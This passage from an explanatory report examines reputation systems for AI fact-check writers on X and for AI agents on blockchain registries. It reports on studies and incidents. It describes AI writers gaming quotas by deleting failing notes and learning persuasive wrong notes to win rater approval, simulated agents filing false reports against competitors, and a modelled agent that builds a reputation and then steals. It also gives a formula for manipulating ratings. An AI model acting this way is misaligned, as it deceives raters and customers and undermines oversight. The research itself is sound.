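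After that, the raters' verdicts determine how many notes an account may write. X subtracts the number of notes that raters rejected from the number they accepted, then divides by the total, including undecided notes. An account that scores 10% may write 50 notes a day, one that scores 15% may write 200, and one that scores 20% may write 500. For example, an account with 20 accepted and 5 rejected notes among its last 100 scores 15%, and five more rejections would cut its limit from 200 notes a day to 50. If raters reject three of the last five notes on which they reach a verdict, the limit falls to 5. An AI account with the average human writer's record would also be limited to about 5 notes a day.

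This is a steep penalty, but an account can avoid part of it by deleting a note before the verdict. The deleted note still counts towards the total, but not as a rejection. If an account has written 100 notes, of which 20 were accepted and 10 are heading for rejection, deleting those 10 in time gives it a rate of 20% instead of 10%, and a limit of 500 instead of 50.

X's own AI writer, the Community Writer, automatically deletes its notes when a statistical model predicts that they will fail. It checks for new ratings every minute, and the model sometimes makes its prediction from as few as three. This is meant to save raters' time. A scientist likewise suffers less for withdrawing a weak claim early than for defending it. But an accurate note that its first three readers dislike may be deleted before anyone else sees it.

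SpaceXAI has released the Community Writer's code and prompts. The public doesn't know who runs most of the other AI accounts or which models they use. Operators can also change the model behind an account, so an account's good record may come from a model that no longer writes its notes.

### An AI writer and human writers on the same posts

Li and Bakker ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. One model, Grok-4-fast, searched the web and X for evidence. Another, GPT-5-mini, decided whether each post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. It declined to write notes for 29% of posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, and for another 7% because there was too little evidence. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, 814 of which had both AI and human notes. These notes received 108,169 ratings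 from 42,521 raters.

The AI writer did worse by the simplest measure, the share of notes that X showed (13.1%, against 18.0% for human notes). But it could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write at any time. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI's. The human notes also received more ratings (a median of 51, against 22), which helped their scores.

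Li and Bakker compared individual ratings. Among raters near the political centre, human notes averaged about 0.79 and AI notes about 0.10 higher. The AI's advantage was nearly as large among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones, and the fitted curve implies that people far enough to the right preferred the human notes. So the claim that AI notes did better across the political spectrum is true of the average ratings, but only barely among right-leaning raters.

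In a second analysis, the researchers recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. Slightly more AI notes would have qualified for display, but that difference could easily be due to chance. When the same person had rated an AI note and a human note on one post, they rated the two equally 71.0% of the time, the AI note higher 15.8% of the time and the human note higher 13.2% of the time, a slight preference for this AI writer's notes.

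### Why the studies disagree

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the think tank R Street Institute, found a much larger advantage for AI notes, which X showed twice as often as human ones. It analysed 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, of which 24 AI accounts had written 31,464. An earlier Columbia Journalism Review article, *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), had found AI notes neither obviously better nor obviously worse.

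The first two studies compared different notes and treated undecided ones differently, which can explain most of the disagreement between their results. The last row of this table shows R Street's second measure applied to Li and Bakker's published rates.

| Notes compared | Measure | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notes on X | Shown to the public | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| All notes with a verdict | Accepted | 88.8% | 68.5% |
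| Notes on one AI writer's posts | Shown to the public | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| The same, with a verdict | Accepted | 92% | 81% |

Human volunteers write notes on any post, including posts that hardly anyone sees or rates, while AI accounts choose from lists of posts that other users have questioned. X showed human notes twice as often on the posts in Li and Bakker's sample as it did across the whole site. This suggests that much of the AI advantage in R Street's first comparison comes from the choice of posts. About 18% of R Street's human notes call the post not misleading, a kind of note that AI accounts can't submit. Leaving these out would raise the human rate to 10.8% at most.

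Among notes that received a verdict, AI notes have the higher success rate in both samples because raters seldom reject them. However, this measure leaves out most notes. R Street divided the undecided AI notes into 7,040 that had too few ratings and, by its percentages, about 15,500 that a filter had blocked because their support came mainly from one political side. If the blocked notes counted as failures, the AI success rate would fall from 88.8% to about 26%. R Street doesn't give the same breakdown for human notes, so its figures don't show whether AI notes would still have the higher rate.

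The magazine's finding is harder to explain. The magazine covered eight accounts over about two months, when there were still few AI notes, but R Street found an AI advantage in every month. The magazine doesn't report the rates behind its conclusion. It found that quality varied greatly among AI accounts, as it did in R Street's data, where the seven most productive AI accounts all had success rates above 86% and two small ones had rates of 32% and 46%.

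### Whether raters reward truth

These comparisons measured whether raters approved of the notes and did not check the notes against ground truth. Wojcik and colleagues warned that large groups might rate a misleading note as helpful because it fits what they already believe. Requiring agreement between raters who usually disagree removes errors that please only one side, but an error that both sides find plausible can still pass, as it can when a panel of model judges shares a mistake.

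Some evidence suggests that approved notes are usually right. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines, which found 97% of them entirely accurate. But people wrote those notes, and approval might be a less reliable sign of accuracy if an AI writer learns to win it.

The reasons raters gave in Li and Bakker's study suggest that AI notes were more acceptable rather than more correct. Raters who found fault with a note could tick reasons for it. They called 24.0% of AI notes and 22.6% of human notes incorrect, no clear difference. AI notes did better on sources and tone, with 15.4% marked as argumentative or biased against 22.3% of human notes. They did worse on relevance, with 36.6% marked as unnecessary against 25.7%. (These figures average the share of critical ratings that gave each reason.)

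Raters can reject an accurate note. R Street describes an AI note that correctly said a public figure had attended a security conference in Germany, when the post was about the discussion there. Another note corrected a cartoon character's origin in a post that was obviously a joke. Such notes waste readers' time and raters are right to reject them, but the penalty is the same as for a false note. A developer who treats every rejection as an error will teach a model about manners and relevance as well as truth.

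Organised campaigns can also change a verdict. CJR describes a note disputing a post's claim that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin injections. Raters gave the note helpful status within about three hours. The account behind the post then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost that status. CJR found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another.

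Raters also need sources they can check. Li and Bakker's AI writer had its greatest advantage on health, conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, where authoritative sources are plentiful. It had little or no advantage on images and videos that might be AI-generated, where there may be no source to cite. Many AI notes rely on professionals' work, since their most cited sources include Reuters, the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes. If nobody has investigated a claim, an AI account that follows the rules will probably write nothing, which prevents a confident error but leaves the post uncorrected.

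### Notes that too few people rate

A note generally needs at least 10 ratings before it can appear and 5 before raters can reject it. In June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than 10 ratings, according to Miller and colleagues. The public doesn't see these notes, even when they are accurate. An AI account loses little when its notes are among them, because X's main 14-day calculation leaves them out.

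R Street calculated that if enough people rated the 7,040 neglected AI notes, about 6,193 more would appear, more than doubling the number of AI notes the public had seen. It considers this estimate conservative. The calculation assumes that neglected notes are as good as those with a verdict. This is doubtful because people may decline to rate notes they don't find helpful, as Miller and colleagues point out.

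More AI notes could worsen the shortage of ratings, because AI accounts add notes but no ratings. So far, AI notes have needed fewer ratings than human notes for each one displayed. R Street divided all ratings by the number of notes displayed and got 304 ratings per AI note and 908 per human note. In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of all notes and 52% of displayed ones while using 22% of ratings, partly because it deletes failing notes early and avoids posts that few people will see. Still, R Street estimates that raters spent about 6,900 hours over seven months on AI notes that they then called unnecessary.

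It is uncertain whether volunteers will keep doing this work. In 2025, before AI notes were common, Indicator reported that fewer people were staying with the program. Of those who wrote their first note in January 2024, 67% wrote another within four months, compared with 54% of those who started in February 2025. People were about 5% more likely to write again if their first note appeared publicly, so competition from AI writers might drive some away. But the number of human notes held roughly steady over the seven months R Street studied, and the daily number of displayed notes rose 86% in the year after AI writing began.

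Miller and colleagues report that 42% of posts with a displayed note have only AI notes. They infer that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write their own. Even without the AI note, volunteers might not have written about some of these posts. A human writer who investigates a post independently may notice an error in the AI's note that a rater who reads only the note and its sources might miss.

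### Training on the raters' verdicts

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed using the ratings to train the AI writers, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A second model would first learn to predict how different kinds of users would rate a draft note. The scoring formula would then turn these predictions into an expected score, which would be the writer's reward.

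In the earlier example, a note that pleased only the left would earn 0.1 and one that satisfied both sides would earn 0.45. A policy trained this way gains little by flattering one side, as it could with a judge who has a known political preference. But the researchers expect other forms of judge hacking. A model might learn to write notes that sound neutral and cite impressive sources but are wrong. It might also adopt a bland style that offends nobody. To counter this, they suggest giving extra reward for new approaches and letting raters read a debate between AI systems about the note.

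X has since adopted part of the idea. One of the two models in the Community Writer is a version of Grok trained further on what raters found helpful in the past. Miller and colleagues don't report whether this made its notes more accurate. Even without that training, the system would select for raters' approval, because each model writes up to three drafts and ClaimOpinion picks the one that raters seem most likely to accept. As in Arcadia Alignment's experiment with selected solutions, choosing the draft with the highest predicted score can favour persuasive errors.

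The Community Writer can also respond to criticism before anyone retrains it. A filter compares each draft with the system's latest 100 accepted notes and latest 100 failures, and rejects drafts that repeat a specific past mistake.

Since February 2026, Grok has drafted "collaborative notes", which it revises in response to contributors' ratings and written suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context. Notes improved most when the adopted suggestion challenged the draft's main claim, the kind of improvement Mill expected from criticism. However, they again measured improvement by the raters' score, and their analysis of what drove it covered only 285 revisions. Collaborative notes also reached the public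 less often than other notes, partly because too few people took part.

### What a false note costs

In October 2025 an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle wrote a note on a television clip of a large protest in Boston that month, wrongly stating that the video was from 2017. Raters never approved the note, so the public shouldn't have seen it, but contributors can see notes before raters reach a verdict. Screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on the claim in a post that was later deleted. The AI account eventually posted a correction.

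A month later, the bot was still the program's most productive writer, with 1,143 notes since the start of September (Mantzarlis, 2025, *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*). Under the rules of June 2026, a note like this would bring its account almost no penalty if it stayed undecided, however widely screenshots of it spread. If raters formally rejected it, it would count as one rejection, the same as a note that needlessly corrected a joke.

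That penalty also doesn't depend on how confident the note is. Notes don't include probabilities, and the quota formula treats "this video is from 2017" and "this video may be from 2017" alike. Raters might forgive the second more readily, but they can also fault a note for "opinion or speculation", so a cautious note may be less likely to be accepted than a flat statement, even when caution is justified.

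The lower quota applies to the account and affects its operator, not the model. If raters had rejected most of Li and Bakker's notes, GPT-5-mini would have gone on answering other people's questions as before. Operators do respond to bad results. R Street reports that the developer of an early AI writer found it was producing too many mediocre notes and improved it with a stronger filter for satire and rhetorical questions. But operators can also run several accounts, so one whose account loses its quota may still be able to post notes through another.

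## Reputation scores for AI agents

AI agents are models that carry out tasks such as buying data or managing money. Markets for them often have no owner who can remove a bad agent, as X can close an account that keeps posting bad notes. A customer may have to decide within seconds whether to pay a stranger's agent for an answer. A public reputation would help the customer choose, and might also give the agent something to lose, as the chemist has.

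### An open registry of agents

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a standard for AI agents' reputations on Ethereum, a blockchain (a public record that many computers keep jointly, so that no single company can alter it). It outlines three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a description of its services. The reputation registry stores customers' ratings. The validation registry is for independent checks, for example by someone who reruns the job and has money at stake.

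In that first draft, an agent had to authorise a customer before the customer could rate it. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, still required a signature from the agent's owner or operator, and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The version that went live in January 2026 has neither rule. Any account can give an agent almost any score, unless the account belongs to that agent's owner or operator. This prevents agents from blocking their critics, but it also allows ratings from people who have never used the service.

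*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined everything recorded up to 13 May 2026 in the identity and reputation registries on Ethereum and two other blockchains. It found no working validation registry.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
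| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers who share a funder with other reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the identities are placeholders. The study treats reviewers as coordinated if the same account first funded their wallets. Shared funding suggests fake reviews but doesn't prove them, since one company might fund wallets for many unrelated customers. But the largest groups also reused the same scores and labels on one agent after another, and the lack of evidence for real transactions doesn't depend on who funded the wallets.

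Scores are cheap to manipulate because the registry offers a plain average of ratings that can be almost any number. If an agent has n ratings that average m, a single rating of (n + 1) × T − n × m moves the average to any target T. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to 0. Limiting ratings to 100 would stop this attack, but the typical agent has so few ratings that one more perfect score lifts its average past 90. Submitting that score on Base costs about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent there had received $0.70 in payments.

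The standard's designers expected other services to filter the reviewers and compute better scores, and didn't intend customers to trust the raw average. Xiong and colleagues found that the services for judging reviewers didn't exist yet. They recommend using medians, asking for proof of payment, and counting wallets with a common funder as one reviewer. Proof of payment would help less than it seems to, because an operator can pay its own agent from a second wallet. The problem seems to have continued since May. At the end of November, the data service ASPERN counted 911,582 ratings. Ten addresses had written 34% of them, and 92% of rated agents had only one rater.

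Many of the ratings also don't measure whether an agent's claims are true. Reviewers use the same field for response time, revenue in dollars and whether the agent can be reached. An agent could score 100 for answering every request promptly, even if its answers were wrong.

### Cashing in a good reputation

Even if every rating came from a real customer, an agent might gain by building a good reputation and then cheating its customers. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that attracts more business as its score and the record behind it improve. In each period, the agent either works honestly for a fee or takes as much of its customers' money as it can and starts again with almost no reputation.

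Suppose customers entrust an agent with $1,000 a week. It can earn an honest fee of 6%, or $60, or steal 70%, or $700. If it values each week's income at 90% of the week before and its reputation holds steady, working honestly forever is worth $60/(1 − 0.9) = $600. Stealing is worth more, even without counting what the agent will earn later under a new name. A more patient agent that valued each week's income at 95% of the week before would value honest work at $1,200, so it would steal only if starting again under a new name were worth more than $500.

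A better reputation can increase an agent's incentive to steal. If the impatient agent's business doubles, honest work is worth $1,200 and theft $1,400, so the extra gain from stealing doubles to $200. A surgeon could in theory make the same calculation, but can't easily return under another name. ERC-8004 provides what Gatta and colleagues call a protocol identity, a lasting entry in a registry, but not an economic identity, which would tie that entry to a person or company that can be made to pay. An operator can even transfer the entry, and so could sell a good record to a buyer who plans to exploit it.

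A deposit can make honesty the better choice. Suppose the impatient agent must lock up $200, a fifth of the money it handles, and loses it if it steals. Theft now brings in only $500. Honest work also becomes less profitable, because the agent could have invested the $200 elsewhere. If that investment would have earned 3% a week, or $6, honest work is worth $54/(1 − 0.9) = $540, still more than the $500 from theft.

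Gatta and colleagues prove that, among agents that never steal, a larger deposit never increases the effort they put into their work and may reduce it. Better work attracts more business, but more business requires a larger deposit. In the example, an additional $100 of business earns $6 without a deposit and $5.40 with one, so the agent has less reason to spend money on quality. For an agent that sells answers, quality includes checking them, so a measure against fraud could lead to more careless errors. However, agents in the model forfeit the deposit only for deliberate theft. If they also forfeited it for careless errors, they might check more, provided that somebody could find the errors.

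*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits customers' losses instead. Each agent sets a limit on how much it will risk on agents it has dealt with, and a payment to a stranger must pass along a chain of such limits. If honest agents' limits towards a group of swindlers add up to $20, the honest agents never have more than $20 in total at risk with that group, however many fake identities it creates. The limits protect only the money customers pay, so a customer who pays two cents for a false answer can still lose much more by acting on it.

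### Making each lie cost more

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied scores for a particular kind of statement, one agent's report that another has broken the rules. A small language model reads the accused agent's recent actions and decides whether the report is valid. The reporter's score is then

score = (2 + t) / (3 + t + penalty)

where t is the number of its reports that proved valid. A new agent starts at 2/3. The penalty depends on f, the number of its reports that proved false, and Ye and Steinhardt compare three ways of setting it. The equal penalty is f, so a false report costs as much as a true one earns. The fixed penalty is k × f, and the rising penalty is k × (1 + 2 + … + f). For an agent that lies in half of its reports, with k = 3, the formula gives these scores:

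| Reports so far | Equal penalty | Fixed penalty | Rising penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.007 |

Under the fixed penalty, one true and one false report together add 1 to the top of the fraction and 4 to the bottom, so the score of an agent that lies half the time settles at 0.25. The agent can then keep lying at that rate without lowering its score further. An agent that lies in fewer than one report in seven can stay above its starting score indefinitely.

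Ye and Steinhardt therefore penalize each lie more than the last, so that the first counts 3, the second 6 and the third 9. If an agent keeps lying in any steady share of its reports, its score then falls towards zero. After ten false reports, an agent needs 60 true ones to get back to its starting score under the fixed penalty and 330 under the rising one.

The rising penalty also hurts honest agents, because it treats mistakes as lies and counts them permanently. An agent that is wrong in one report out of a hundred would have a score of 0.86 after 1,000 reports, but only 0.40 after 10,000. The experiments lasted 15 rounds, too few to show this effect. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) describes a platform on which old ratings gradually lose weight. That would protect honest agents from this effect, but it would also let a liar recover its score by waiting.

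None of these penalties depends on stated confidence. A false report worded "I suspect this agent is cheating" receives the same penalty as one worded "this agent is certainly cheating."

The liar loses influence over which agents are investigated. Each report adds the reporter's score to a total for the accused agent, and the small model investigates once that total reaches 2/3. A single new agent can therefore trigger an investigation, while agents with a score of 0.07 would need to file ten reports. A liar whose score has fallen sharply can still compete for rewards, and leaves the market only if another agent's report against it succeeds.

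### How the simulated agents behaved

The researchers tested the scores in three simulated settings, in which agents marketed products on social media, competed to give the answer that users preferred, or fished in a shared lake. Half of the agents were meant to misbehave. In some runs, the researchers had fine-tuned these agents on bad medical advice and insecure code. In others, they prompted the agents to win at all costs, sometimes with hints or explicit instructions to abuse the reporting system.

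At first, any report removed its target from the market. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the fine-tuned agents filed false reports against competitors without being trained or told to, and good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting, their reports were mostly accurate, probably because overfishing by one agent harms all the others, including the dishonest ones.

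The table compares five removal rules in the runs with fine-tuned agents. A higher figure means the rule removed more of the noncompliant agents for each compliant agent it removed, and random removal would score 1.

| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every reported agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Also remove anyone whose report fails the check | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
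| Check, and score reporters with the equal penalty | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Check, and score reporters with the rising penalty | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The rising penalty ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. Removing false reporters outright worked best in five of the six combinations where the prompts hinted at abuse or demanded it. But with fine-tuned chatbots, removal did worse than chance because it sometimes eliminated honest agents after they or the checking model made a mistake. A harsh penalty is safe only when the checking model is reliable and honest agents seldom err.

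Small differences in the table mean little. When the researchers repeated the rising penalty with four runs instead of eight, the marketing figure was 3.40. A language model also decided which agents had really broken the rules, and it agreed with a stronger model 81% to 89% of the time. The figures measure whether a rule removed the right agents, so they don't show that any agent became more honest because it had a score to protect.

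Reports about conduct are also easier to check than most factual claims. If one agent accuses another of inventing customer endorsements, the small checking model can read the posts and compare them with the written rules. But records of an agent's behaviour can't show whether its claim that a drug is safe in pregnancy is true. A developer could score factual claims with the same formula, but the checking model would then have to judge medical claims, and agents that shared its mistakes would get higher scores.

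### Whose reputation it is

The chemist's reputation follows her because she is one person, who remembers the consequences of her last error. An ERC-8004 identity belongs to an account, and many accounts can use the same model. If one account loses its standing over a false answer, the others keep theirs, even though they would have given the same answer. As on Community Notes, an operator can also replace the model behind an account. A contributor to the *ERC-8004* discussion thread points out that the standard has no way to verify that a running agent matches its published description.

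New instructions can change an agent's behaviour just as much. In Ye and Steinhardt's prompted runs, the wording of the prompt determined whether an agent was good or bad. A score would predict behaviour best if it applied to one version of a model with one set of instructions and tools, and reset when any of these changed. But then any operator with a bad record could make a trivial change and get the clean slate that Gatta and colleagues warn about.

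Attaching the score to the operator avoids this problem. Constantin (2026), in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*, reports that Cerf, one of the founders of the internet, is joining a project to show who is behind an AI agent. An operator can lose customers and a deposit, and can respond by adding checks or switching to a better model. Gatta and colleagues' theory fits operators best, since it requires someone to weigh future fees against the immediate gain from theft.

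The model has much less at stake, even if it can be sanctioned at all. Its operator could put the score in the prompt and ask the model to be more careful, but the effect would last only while the prompt was in use, unless a developer trained the model on the ratings.

A reputation score can help customers even if it disciplines nobody, because customers who avoid badly rated agents will get fewer false answers. But the ratings have to cover the kind of work the customer needs. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a system, still untested, that keeps separate records for each type of task and gives more weight to stricter checks. In the paper's example, one agent has completed 500 debugging jobs, 92% of them successfully according to automated tests, and another has done 30 security audits, 85% of them successfully according to experts. A customer who needs a security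 audit should choose the second agent, though a single overall score would probably favour the first.

### Claims that nobody can check

A reputation score cannot work where nobody can show that a claim was false. Suppose a customer asks an agent why a medieval treaty collapsed and gets a confident, invented explanation. The customer finds it convincing and rates it 100. The agent keeps its deposit, its score rises, and it will attract more customers with similar questions.

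More checkers would not necessarily help. *Pocket Network Foundation 聯手推 ERC-8294，強化以太坊去中心化 AI 代理驗證* (林, 2026) reports on a draft extension to ERC-8004 that would let customers require validation by several independent operators. But the operators' models could all approve the same made-up claim, since model judges often share mistakes. An agent that correctly told the customer the sources don't settle the question might well get a lower rating for it.
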